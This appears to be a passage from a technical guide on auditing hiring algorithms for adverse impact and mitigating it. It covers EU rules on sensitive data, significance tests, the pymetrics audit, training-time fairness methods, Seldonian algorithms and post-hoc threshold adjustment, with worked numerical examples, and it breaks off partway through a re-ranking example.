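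European data protection law restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. This makes it hard to check a system for racial bias. Van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, discusses Article 10(5), the first exception that the EU's AI Act made for such checks. It covered only providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems such as hiring tools.

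The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that exception with a wider one, Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may still process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. So may deployers, such as an employer that uses a vendor's hiring tool, and so may the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. For these added groups, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Six conditions apply to everyone:

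- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for instance by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives or gets access to the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
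- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

Read literally, the fourth condition stops an employer from showing applicants' race to an outside auditor, so the auditor would have to work from totals the employer calculates. Under the wider permission in Article 4a, a deployer may look for bias but does not have to.

### Testing whether chance could explain the gap

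Once every applicant is assigned to a group, calculating the impact ratio takes one division. The employer knows exactly whom the model selected, so the gap in this hiring round is certain. But that gap may be due to chance, and the model might not produce a similar one with further applicants from the same sources.

The standard check is the two-proportion z-test. Write s₁ and s₂ for the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ for the numbers of applicants, and p for the selection rate of both groups together:

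z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

The bottom line is the typical size of the gap that luck would produce if the model treated both groups alike. In the screening example p is 615/1,500, or 0.41, so

z = (0.48 − 0.27) / √(0.41 × 0.59 × (1/1,000 + 1/500)) = 0.21/0.027 = 7.8

By convention, a z of at least 1.96 in either direction counts as statistically significant, because chance alone produces one that large only 5% of the time. Following the EEOC's guidance, Bommasani and colleagues count a disparity as adverse impact only if the impact ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96. That benchmark may outlast the EEOC's guidelines, because according to the agency's summary, quoted in National Law Review, rescinding the guidelines would not affect how other agencies apply them.

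Now suppose a smaller employer's model selects 12 of 25 applicants from group A and 4 of 15 from group B. The impact ratio is again 0.56, but z is only 1.33. If the model selected from both groups at the same underlying rate, a gap at least this large would still occur about 18% of the time, so the employer can't conclude that the model disadvantages group B. It also can't conclude that the model is fair, because even if the true selection rates were 0.48 and 0.27, a test with 40 applicants would reach significance only about a quarter of the time.

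A confidence interval makes this easier to see. With a and b as the numbers selected in each group, an approximate 95% interval for the impact ratio runs from the measured ratio divided by k to the measured ratio multiplied by k, where

k = exp( 1.96 × √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂) )

| Selected in group A | Selected in group B | Impact ratio | z | 95% interval for the ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
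| 480 of 1,000 | 135 of 500 | 0.56 | 7.8 | 0.48 to 0.66 |
| 12 of 25 | 4 of 15 | 0.56 | 1.33 | 0.22 to 1.41 |
| 200 of 400 | 156 of 400 | 0.78 | 3.1 | 0.67 to 0.91 |

The data in the second row are compatible with a model that selects group B at a fifth of group A's rate, and also with one that selects group B more often than group A. The third row meets both of the usual rule's conditions for adverse impact, but the true ratio could well be above 0.8, because the z-test is only a test of whether the two rates differ at all. With enough applicants, even rates of 0.50 and 0.49 will show a statistically significant difference. An auditor should report the interval alongside the verdict.

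None of these formulas accounts for errors in the group labels. An audit of a million applicants with inferred race will have a very narrow interval, but it may be centered on the wrong value. McCartan and colleagues warn that in large samples, the bias from even small violations of a method's assumptions outweighs the sampling error.

### Many comparisons and small groups

At the 1.96 threshold, each test of a fair model has a 5% chance of a false alarm. An auditor who runs 20 independent tests has a 64% chance of at least one. The four-fifths rule makes this worse when there are several groups, because it compares each group with the one that had the highest rate, and that rate can be highest partly by chance.

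The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a gap counts only if luck would produce one that large less than 0.25% of the time, which requires a z of about 3. This guards well against false alarms but misses many real gaps. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Bommasani and colleagues use, is more lenient. It limits the expected share of flagged gaps that are false alarms to 5%.

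It works on p-values. A p-value is the probability that luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the measured one. Suppose five comparisons give p-values of 0.003, 0.015, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. The auditor sorts them from smallest to largest and compares them in order with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, which are one-fifth, two-fifths and so on of 0.05. The third is the last to fall below its limit, so the auditor flags the first three. Without a correction, the auditor would flag four, and with the Bonferroni correction, only one.

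Corrections don't help with groups that are too small. Suppose 12 applicants are Black women over 40 and the model selects 2 of them. If their true selection rate were 0.48, like group A's, the model would select 2 or fewer about 3% of the time, which looks like evidence of a problem. If it had selected 3, the chance of selecting that many or fewer would be 9%, above the usual 5% threshold.

The analyst can combine several hiring rounds if neither the model nor the applicants have changed much. The analyst can also move the small group's rate towards the overall rate, with a larger adjustment for smaller groups. For example, giving the overall rate of 0.41 the weight of 20 extra applicants moves the estimate for the 12 women from 0.17 to 0.32. This avoids overreacting to noise, but it also shrinks a real disparity, so the analyst should publish the raw counts too and have someone read the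 rejected applications, which takes an afternoon for a group of 12.

### One position at a time

An employer or a vendor may use similar models for many jobs, and pooling the results can hide a gap. Suppose the model for one job selects 200 of 400 applicants from group A and 60 of 200 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.60 against group B. The model for another job selects 120 of 400 from group A and 100 of 200 from group B, a ratio of 0.60 against group A. Together the two models select 40% of each group, so the pooled ratio is 1.

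Pooling can also create a gap that exists in neither job. Suppose one job accepts 60% of applicants from each group and another accepts 20%. If group B mostly applies for the second, its pooled acceptance rate will be lower even though both models treat the groups identically.

Bommasani and colleagues studied 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, made between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as processing speed, planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, the vendor pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. Applicants who scored above 0.5 got a "recommend". The models recommended about 58% of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider the rest.

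The pooled selection rates were 58.3% for White applicants, 56.8% for Hispanic applicants, 53.3% for Asian applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was therefore 0.90, which is above 0.8 and consistent with what pymetrics' researchers had published earlier. The results changed when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, excluding positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

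| Group | Positions tested | With adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The correction removes nearly all the findings for Hispanic applicants but well under half of those for Black applicants. Of the applications from Black people, 25.9% went to positions with adverse impact against Black applicants. The corresponding figure for Asian applicants was 14.7%. If both groups had been recommended for those positions at the rate of the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have been recommended. Even grouping positions by occupation hid most of this adverse impact. The impact ratios for Black and Asian applicants fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering.

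These disparities arose even though the games contain no overt demographic information and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers had examined seven of the models and confirmed that their training included a constraint against adverse impact. A model can satisfy such a constraint on its developer's data and still produce a gap among the people who later apply, which may explain the disparities. An employer should therefore measure the gap again on its actual applicants.

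The missing race data weaken the study somewhat. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted, because they could not test positions where too few applicants stated their race or count affected applicants who didn't state it. They are right about the totals, but if the people who stated their race differed from those who didn't, the measured ratio for a given position could be too high or too low. The applicants also came from many countries, with London the most common city, so the figures are not a count of violations of US law. The study did not measure who was qualified, so it cannot establish whether the models were job-related or whether a less discriminatory algorithm was available. It also covers only one vendor, which used games, and models that read résumés may behave differently.

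There is still a strong case for testing by position, because US guidelines define adverse impact job by job. But this leaves smaller samples, and 974 of the 1,746 positions had no test for Black applicants. A stratified test can use the small positions by comparing the groups within each one and then adding up the differences. It avoids the false gap that arises when groups apply for different jobs, but gaps in opposite directions still cancel out, so it should supplement the separate tests.

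Bommasani and colleagues also followed individual applicants across employers. Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four, and among those who applied to ten, 4% from all ten. To see how much of this was chance, the researchers calculated how often every application would be rejected if the applicant were picked separately at random for each position. The actual rates were consistently higher. Kline and colleagues had earlier sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and in that experiment the same calculation closely matched the actual rates.

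The likely reason is that pymetrics stored each person's game results for 330 days and fed them to every model that assessed that person. Some employers shared a model, so rejection by one guaranteed rejection by the other. In a simulation with 939 applicants and 495 models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But people who applied fairly widely would need 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. An impact ratio can miss this harm completely, because the people rejected everywhere they apply need not share a protected characteristic.

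## Building fairness into the training data and the training objective

An employer that has measured a gap in its screening model can train a new model that should have a smaller gap. It can change the training records or change what the training procedure optimizes. Either way, it needs to know each past applicant's group. Most of these methods don't need new applicants' groups, which avoids the most obvious form of disparate treatment.

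### Reweighing the records

Suppose the 1,500 applicants in the screening example become the training data for the next model. The label "qualified" appears on 50% of group A's records but 30% of group B's, so proxies for group membership help predict the label even if the employer deletes the group column. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) trained a decision tree to predict high income from census records. The gap between its selection rates for men and women was 16.5 percentage points with the sex column and 16.7 without it.

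Their method, reweighing, removes the association between group and label by giving each record a weight. If group and label were unrelated, the share of records from group a with label y would be P(a)P(y). The actual share is P(a, y). Multiplying each record by the ratio of the two turns the actual share into the expected one:

w(a, y) = P(a)P(y) / P(a, y)

For qualified members of group B, P(a) is 500/1,500 and P(y) is 650/1,500, so the expected share is 0.144. Their actual share is 150/1,500, or 0.10, which gives a weight of 1.44.

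| | Records | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified, group A | 500 | 0.289 | 0.333 | 0.87 | 433 |
| Unqualified, group A | 500 | 0.378 | 0.333 | 1.13 | 567 |
| Qualified, group B | 150 | 0.144 | 0.100 | 1.44 | 217 |
| Unqualified, group B | 350 | 0.189 | 0.233 | 0.81 | 283 |

In the weighted data, 43% of each group is qualified. During training, an error on a qualified member of group B counts 1.44 times as much as it would without weighting, and an error on a qualified member of group A counts 0.87 times as much.

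This makes sense if the difference in labels comes from the recruiters' prejudice. If the labels are accurate, the weights hide a real difference, and the employer's model makes more errors as a result. Kamiran and Calders calculate the minimum number of errors that equalizing selection rates would add to a perfectly accurate model. By their formula, the minimum in the screening example is 100 errors, or 133 if the employer also has to keep the number of interviews the same. The specification allows 15.

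Balanced training data also don't guarantee balanced decisions. Suppose the new model achieves equalized odds with the same true and false positive rates as in the earlier example, 0.80 and 0.16. It then selects 44% of each group in the weighted data, but among real applicants, who aren't weighted, its impact ratio is still only 0.73. In *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) compared these weights with weighting every example equally across 11 datasets and found no significant difference in the trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

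### Resampling, relabelling and repairing

When a training procedure can't use weights, resampling can produce the same proportions by copying and dropping records. In the screening data, the analyst would copy 67 records of qualified people from group B and 67 of unqualified people from group A, and drop 67 from each of the other two categories. The copies add no new information about qualified members of group B, and a flexible model may memorize them.

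Kamiran and Calders also describe relabelling, which they call massaging. A preliminary model ranks the records, and the analyst then changes the labels of the 67 highest-ranked "unqualified" members of group B to "qualified" and those of the 67 lowest-ranked "qualified" members of group A to "unqualified". Relabelling is defensible if prejudice decided the borderline cases, but if independent assessors graded the applications, it replaces good labels with false ones.

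Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, object that resampling and relabelling disturb the relationships between the label and every other feature. Their method edits only the group column. In the screening data, it would record 118 qualified members of group A as members of group B, so that about 43% of each recorded group is again qualified. However, this can only affect a model that takes group membership as an input, because the rest of the training data is unchanged.

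Another approach is to repair the features. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) ranks each person within their group, then replaces their value with the one at the same rank in a distribution midway between the groups' own. In the paper's invented example, women's test scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The common distribution averages 475 with a standard deviation of 75. A woman who scored 750 and a man who scored 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both get 625. A partial repair moves each score only part of the way, so at half strength the woman gets 687.5 and the man 562.5.

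The repair treats people with equal rank within their own groups as having equal merit, which is a strong assumption. It also handles each feature separately, so combinations of features can still reveal the group. Suppose that after repair, half of each group has a high test score and half has long experience. In group A these are the same people, and in group B they are different people. A model that requires both will select half of group A and nobody from group B. The employer also has to know a new applicant's group to repair their scores, and would give different values to people from different groups with identical results.

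Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, conclude that feature repair does little on its own, because it left the impact ratio unchanged in three datasets. But they calculated that ratio from the labels in the data, which feature repair does not change, so the ratio would have stayed the same however well the method worked.

Learned representations go further and replace the whole record with a new list of numbers. A model computes the list so that it keeps what predicts qualification and loses what reveals the group. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) proves that it cannot fully do both if later cases resemble the training data. Roughly, ordinary training picks up group membership only because it helps to predict the label, so removing it makes the predictions worse. (If the labels are prejudiced, the employer may be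 glad to lose some of that accuracy.)

A representation can also remove the gap between groups by destroying useful information in the data. One method that Oldfield and colleagues tested reduced the positive labels in the COMPAS data from 2,795 to 161. In a German credit dataset, it gave all 1,000 applicants the label "good credit", which removed the gap but made the dataset useless for training a credit model.

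### Putting the requirement into the objective

None of these data methods takes the employer's tolerance as an input. Constrained training does. With T for a group's true positive rate, the specification's main requirement becomes:

minimize the average loss, subject to |T(A) − T(B)| ≤ 0.05

The loss measures how far each score is from the label. For a qualified applicant, it shrinks as the score approaches 1.

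The constraint is hard to use with gradient descent, the usual training procedure. Gradient descent calculates how a tiny change in each of the model's weights would change the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this many times. Suppose one step raises an applicant's score from 0.620 to 0.621. The loss changes a little, but with a threshold of 0.5 the decision stays the same. The true positive rate changes only when somebody crosses the threshold, and then it jumps, by 1/150 for a qualified member of group B. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it to determine which way to move the weights. Selection rates have the same problem. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, give this as the reason that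 gradient methods don't suit constraints on rates.

### The reductions method

In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) turn the constrained problem into a series of ordinary training runs that differ only in how much weight each record gets. This avoids differentiating a rate, and it works with any training software that accepts weighted records.

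They set the problem up as a game between a learner, which chooses a model, and a constraint player, which sets a price λ for each constraint. Both of them are parts of the algorithm. The learner makes the following quantity as small as it can, and the constraint player makes it as large as it can:

L = error rate + the sum of (price × violation) over all constraints

A violation is the amount by which a rate exceeds its bound, and it is negative if there is room to spare. The game goes as follows:

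1. The constraint player starts with equal prices on opposite constraints, such as "group B's rate is too high" and "group B's rate is too low". These cancel, so the first run is ordinary training.
2. The learner converts the current prices into a cost for selecting or rejecting each person in the training data, and trains the model with the lowest total cost.
3. The constraint player measures the new model's rates and shifts the prices towards the constraints it violates.
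4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until neither player could improve its result by more than a small preset amount.

The output is a mixture of all the models produced during training. For each new applicant, the software picks one of them at random and uses its decision.

The constraints compare each group's rate with the overall rate, not with the other group's, which is easy to miss when setting the tolerance. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) notes that in one software version of the method, two groups can differ by up to twice the bound the user enters. In the screening example, a bound of 0.05 would allow a gap of 0.065. A bound of 0.025 keeps the gap within 0.05 whatever the group sizes.

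### Two rounds by hand

Suppose the learner's only input is one feature with three values: a degree, a trade certificate but no degree, or neither. It can select or reject each category as a whole, and it has no access to anyone's group.

| | Qualified, group A | Qualified, group B | Unqualified, both groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Degree | 400 | 105 | 110 |
| Certificate only | 10 | 30 | 50 |
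| Neither | 90 | 15 | 690 |

In round 1, every record has a weight of 1, so the learner selects a category if most of its members are qualified. It selects people with a degree (505 qualified, 110 unqualified) and rejects those with only a certificate (40 qualified, 50 unqualified) and those with neither (105 qualified, 690 unqualified). This degree-only model makes the same number of each kind of decision as the original screening model, with true positive rates of 0.80 for group A and 0.70 for group B. The overall true positive rate is 505/650, or 0.777. Group A is within 0.025 of that, but group B is 0.077 below it.

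The constraint player therefore puts a price on group B's shortfall. The algorithm calculates prices from a preset step size and limit, but 0.065 gives convenient numbers here. Selecting a qualified applicant used to cost nothing. The new costs are:

Group B: −λ/P(qualified and in B) + λ/P(qualified) = −0.065/0.10 + 0.065/0.433 = −0.50

Group A: λ/P(qualified) = 0.065/0.433 = 0.15

Selecting a qualified member of group B earns a reward because it raises that group's rate. The reward is reduced because the selection also raises the overall rate, which group B's rate has to keep up with. Selecting a qualified member of group A raises the overall rate but not group B's, so it now incurs a penalty.

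Rejecting a qualified applicant still costs 1. A record's weight is the difference between the costs of accepting and rejecting the applicant, so qualified applicants now have a weight of 1.50 in group B and 0.85 in group A. Unqualified applicants keep a weight of 1.

**Round 2.** The learner trains again with the new weights. Among people with only a certificate, qualified people now have a total weight of 0.85 × 10 + 1.50 × 30 = 53.5 and unqualified people have 50, so the learner selects this category too. Its decisions for the other two categories don't change. The true positive rate rises to 0.82 for group A and 0.90 for group B, so group B's rate is now too far above group A's. The constraint player then shifts its penalties in the opposite direction.

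Neither model meets the tolerance alone, since the gap in true positive rates is 0.10 for the degree-only model and 0.08 in the other direction for the degree-or-certificate model. The mixture that meets it with the fewest errors uses the degree-or-certificate model for three-eighths of applicants and the degree-only model for the rest. The true positive rates are then 0.81 and 0.78 on average, and the number of errors rises from 255 to about 259, well within the limit. With enough rounds, the algorithm gets close to this mixture.

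The weights on qualified applicants, 0.85 and 1.50, happen to be close to the 0.87 and 1.44 from reweighing. But reweighing calculates its weights once from the data, while the reductions method adjusts its weights after checking what each trained model does.

A drawback of the mixture is that two people with identical records can get different answers. An applicant with only a certificate gets an interview with a probability of three-eighths, and the employer would have to explain to a rejected applicant that the result depended on which model the software drew. The employer also has to store every model in the mixture, which *FIFA* (2022) describes as less feasible for very large models.

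As an alternative, Agarwal and colleagues offer a grid search, which tries a range of fixed penalties for unfairness and keeps the single model with the best trade-off. Here it would return one of the two models that fail. With four groups, a grid search for equalized odds would have to cover six dimensions, which they consider too computationally demanding.

The method covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, but not predictive parity. Predictive parity is a condition on the people a model selects, and different models select different people. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2019) presents an algorithm that can handle predictive parity.

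### Penalties and hard constraints

A simpler approach is to add a penalty to the objective and train once:

minimize error rate + λ × gap²

This is easy to program, but the employer has to guess which λ will produce the gap it wants. In the three-category example, a λ below about 1.9 produces the degree-only model, with its gap of 0.10. A λ between 1.9 and 40 produces the degree-or-certificate model, with a gap of 0.08 in the other direction. Above 40, the best solution is to reject everyone, because a model that selects nobody has no gap. No value of λ gives an acceptable model. A real model has many more weights and will usually respond more smoothly to changes in λ, but the right λ still depends on the data, and the engineer has to find it by trial and error.

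In *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025) found that raising the penalty did not always reduce the gap on a law school dataset. They attribute this to the optimization problem becoming harder as the penalty grows. They recommend hard constraints, which set the limit directly. For example, the four-fifths rule becomes 0.8 × (group A's selection rate) − (group B's selection rate) ≤ 0, plus a second constraint with the groups swapped. An engineer can impose several such limits at once, though conflicting ones will reduce accuracy.

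Training with a hard constraint still requires a usable gradient, so the software replaces the step from "reject" to "select" with a smooth proxy. Kliachkin and colleagues instead limit the difference between groups' average losses, which is also a proxy if the employer cares about decisions. They add that no existing algorithm is guaranteed to converge for the general problem with neural networks, so an engineer should check that the finished model meets its constraints.

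### How a stand-in can hold while the gap remains

Zafar and colleagues proposed a widely used stand-in in 2017. It limits the covariance between group membership and an applicant's margin, which is the distance of their score above or below the threshold. Khatti and colleagues show that this covariance is proportional to the difference between the two groups' average margins. So the constraint equalizes average margins, which is not the same as equalizing selection rates:

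| | Margins | Average margin | Selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | +0.1, +0.1, +0.1, −0.3 | 0 | 3 of 4 |
| Group B | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, +0.3 | 0 | 1 of 4 |

The covariance is exactly zero because one applicant's very high score offsets three rejections, so the constraint holds even though the impact ratio is 0.33.

Another common stand-in is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

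σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The sigmoid stand-in replaces each decision with σ(margin), but for margins this small the curve is almost a straight line. The stand-in selection rate is 0.50 for both groups, with a gap of less than 0.001. Multiplying the margins by 50 before applying σ makes the curve much steeper and gives stand-in rates of 0.745 and 0.255. These are close to the real selection rates, so training would have to address the gap.

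Khatti and colleagues tested this by training models with various limits on disparate impact. The finished models were far from the limits with an unscaled sigmoid, but matched them closely when margins were multiplied by 50. They explain the difference with a theorem. If every applicant's stand-in value is within γ of 0 or 1, and the stand-in gap is at most ε, then the real gap is at most ε + γ. A stand-in gap of 0.03 with γ = 0.02 would guarantee the specification's tolerance if the constraint were on true positive rates. But a single applicant very close to the threshold, with a stand-in value near 0.5, makes γ so large that the guarantee is useless. Calculating the actual rates after training is much easier and takes seconds.

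### Training against an adversary

Adversarial debiasing trains a second model, the adversary, to predict people's group from the main model's output. Training rewards the main model for predicting the label well and for making the adversary fail. If the output contains no information about the group, all groups have the same selection rate, so the target is demographic parity. If the adversary also receives the true label, the target becomes equalized odds.

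The adversary can also try to predict the group from an internal representation, as in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015). A common method is gradient reversal. A shared part of the network computes the representation, one branch uses it to predict the label, and another uses it to predict the group. Training adjusts the group branch to predict better, but flips the sign of that branch's gradient before passing it to the shared part. The shared weights therefore move in the direction that makes the group harder to predict.

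Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, use gradient reversal for models that their users never train. A tabular foundation model takes a table of labelled past cases together with some new cases, and predicts the new ones without further training. A bank that uses one doesn't change the model's weights, so it has no training step in which to add a constraint. The researchers instead put the fairness objective into the original training, which uses synthetic tables, and each time treat a randomly chosen column as the protected characteristic. The bank then marks which column is protected in its past cases, and doesn't need to supply that characteristic for new clients. However, the strength of the fairness objective is fixed before the bank gets the model, so the bank can choose between versions but can't require a gap of at most 0.05.

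An adversary's failure to predict the group is weak evidence that a representation no longer contains information about it. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, to predict the group from adversarially trained representations. The classifier failed on the raw representations but succeeded after standard rescaling, a routine step in data preparation. The information was still there, in a form the adversary could not use. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) notes that any adversary's accuracy gives only a lower bound on the possible unfairness, because a different adversary might do better. Any other model that uses the representation might also infer the group from it.

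### When a constraint met in training fails later

Even a constraint on the real rates applies only to the training data. A neural network large enough to memorize all 1,500 labels has a true positive rate of 1 in both groups on those records, so it satisfies equal opportunity there without any correction. Its true positive rates may still differ between groups of new applicants.

Less extreme models have a milder version of the problem, because training favours models with small measured gaps, and some of those gaps are small only by chance. Suppose the procedure compares 20 models that all have a true gap of 0.10. With 150 qualified people in group B, the measured gaps have a standard deviation of about 0.04. If the errors were independent, the smallest measured gap would typically be around 0.02. The employer would choose the model with that gap, believe it met the tolerance, and find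 a gap of about 0.10 among new applicants.

Agarwal and colleagues prove a limit on how far their method can exceed its fairness bounds on new data. For most kinds of model, the allowance for sampling error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of relevant records in each group. Halving it for group B therefore requires four times as many qualified members of that group, and adding people to group A does little to help. The proof assumes new applicants come from the same population as the training data.

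### Seldonian algorithms

The simplest protection is to test the trained model on records that played no part in training it. Philip Thomas and colleagues built this test into the training procedure itself, in work they published in *Science* in 2019. They called the result a Seldonian algorithm, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user supplies a requirement and a maximum probability of failure, δ, and the algorithm does the following:

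1. It splits the data into a training part and a safety part.
2. Using only the training part, it finds an accurate model that it expects to pass the safety test.
3. On the safety part, it calculates an upper confidence limit for the model's gap.
4. If that limit is within the tolerance, it returns the model. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

Any of the training methods above could supply the model in step 2. Suppose a candidate has true positive rates of 0.80 and 0.79 on a safety set with 500 qualified people from group A and 150 from group B. The measured gap is only 0.01. With δ = 0.05, split between the two directions that the gap could take, the upper limit is

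0.01 + 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20/500 + 0.79 × 0.21/150) = 0.084

This limit is above 0.05, so the algorithm returns "no solution found". If the safety set had four times as many people and the same rates, the limit would be 0.047 and the model would pass. The specification's own rule for passing is nearly the same test.

The formula assumes that the measured rates roughly follow a bell curve. An alternative, Hoeffding's inequality, doesn't need that assumption and is valid for any sample size, but it gives a much looser limit. Applied to each group's rate, it gives an upper limit of about 0.20 for the same candidate. Getting below 0.05 would take about 22 times as much safety data, none of which the employer could use for training.

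The probability that the algorithm returns a model that breaks the requirement is guaranteed to be at most δ. With δ = 0.05, this does not mean that at least 95% of returned models are fair, because the probability is measured over all runs, including those that return no model. If 1,000 employers run the algorithm on problems where every candidate model breaks the requirement, up to about 50 of them will get a model, and all of those models will be unfair. A returned model therefore deserves more trust if the method usually produces candidates that meet the requirement.

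The guarantee also depends on how the employer uses the safety data. If it gets "no solution found", adjusts the training and tests again on the same records, the error probabilities add up, and after enough attempts a bad model is likely to pass. It needs fresh data for each attempt, or a stricter limit that allows for all of them. The safety records must also be independent draws from the population that will apply later, with correct labels and group memberships. If the employer starts advertising in a different city, or its labels come from prejudiced recruiters, its model can pass the test and still be unfair.

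## Adjusting a trained model's decisions

An employer that buys its screening model from a vendor usually can't retrain it, but it can change which scores lead to an interview. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) shows how to do this with the least loss of accuracy. The method needs only each past applicant's score, group and true label. It is simple, but in comparative tests it has often matched far more elaborate techniques.

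### A threshold for each group

The analyst tries every threshold on past applicants and calculates each group's true positive rate and false positive rate. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate gives one curve per group, called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A strict threshold gives a point near the bottom left, where the model selects almost nobody, and a lenient one gives a point near the top right. If one group's curve is lower, the score is worse at separating that group's qualified members from its unqualified ones.

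Equal opportunity requires the two groups' points to be at the same height but doesn't specify which height, so the analyst compares the harm from errors at different heights. Suppose the screening model's curves include the points below, and every error is equally harmful.

| True positive rate in both groups | Unqualified selected, group A | Unqualified selected, group B | Total errors | Impact ratio |
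| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 50 | 30 | 275 | 0.68 |
| 0.80 | 80 | 50 | 260 | 0.71 |
| 0.90 | 150 | 82 | 297 | 0.72 |

The 0.80 option adds the fewest errors. Group A keeps its threshold of 0.50, and group B's falls to, say, 0.37. The lower threshold selects 15 more qualified and 20 more unqualified people from group B, so accuracy for group B falls from 85% to 84%. Total errors rise from 255 to 260, within the specification's limit of 15 extra errors. The impact ratio rises only from 0.56 to 0.71, so the model still fails the four-fifths rule.

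The number of interviews also increases, from 615 to 650. An employer that can hold only 615 interviews would have to raise both thresholds a little, and some people in group A would lose an interview. Lowering the threshold to 0.37 for everyone would not close the gap, because group A's true positive rate would rise too, to about 0.90 on these figures.

### Equalized odds and the coin flip

With these thresholds the false positive rates still differ, at 0.16 in group A and 0.143 in group B. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point on the plot, and the two curves may not cross anywhere useful. Hardt and colleagues solve this by having the software pick between two thresholds at random. The group's average rates then lie on the straight line between the two thresholds' points on its curve, so a group can reach points below its own curve but never above it.

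To raise group B's false positive rate to 0.16, the software could apply the original threshold of 0.50 half the time and a threshold of 0.27 the other half. The first threshold selects 105 qualified and 30 unqualified people, and the second selects 135 qualified and 82 unqualified people. The average is 120 qualified and 56 unqualified, which gives a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.16. Everyone in group B who scores at least 0.50 gets an interview, and a coin flip decides for the 82 people who score between 0.27 and 0.50.

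The coin flip is hard to defend in hiring. On average, it selects six more unqualified people than a fixed threshold of 0.37 would, and no more qualified ones. It also rejects half of the people who scored between 0.37 and 0.50 while selecting others who scored lower, and it benefits nobody in group A. In a bail system, where a false positive can mean jail, the same step would deliberately detain more people who would not have reoffended. A lottery is easier to justify among applicants with the same score, such as 20 people tied for five places.

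*Attainability and Optimality* (2022) points out that a model adjusted in this way performs no better than the original did for its worst-served group, and often performs worse. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage because it gives the organisation a reason to collect better data on that group. The organisation does have that incentive if the extra errors harm it, but in the meantime the adjusted model randomly denies some qualified applicants an interview.

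They estimated the costs for a lender using 301,536 credit scores from 2003. They counted borrowers as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any debt within the next 18 to 24 months. They assumed the lender would profit only where at least 82% of borrowers avoid default, which means a bad loan costs about 4.6 times as much as refusing a good one.

| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
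| --- | --- |
| One threshold for all races | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With a single threshold, Black borrowers who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. The profit figures are illustrative because Hardt and colleagues used the rate at which borrowers defaulted on any account, which shows the differences between the criteria more clearly. At the usual cut-off for prime loans, that rate was 18%, while the chance of default on a particular new loan was only about 2%.

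They also prove that if the original score is close to the best possible, the adjusted decisions are close to the best that any model could make under the same criterion. But adjusting thresholds does not improve a weak score, and they advise it only when better features and more data are no longer an option.

### Changing positions in a ranking

Many hiring tools produce a ranked list, and recruiters interview from the top until they have enough people. There is no threshold to move, so the software changes applicants' positions in the list. Group B makes up a third of the applicants in the screening example, so a rule could require at least one of its members in the first three places, two in the first six and three in the first nine. The software fills the list from the top, choosing the highest-scoring person left for each place. If that choice would break the rule, it takes the highest-scoring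 person left in group B.

| Position | By score | Re-ranked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A, 0.92 | A, 0.92 |
| 2 | A, 0.90 | A, 0.90 |
| 3 | A, 0.87 | B, 0.85 |
| 4 | B, 0.85 | A, 0.87 |
| 5 | A, 0.84 | A, 0.84 |
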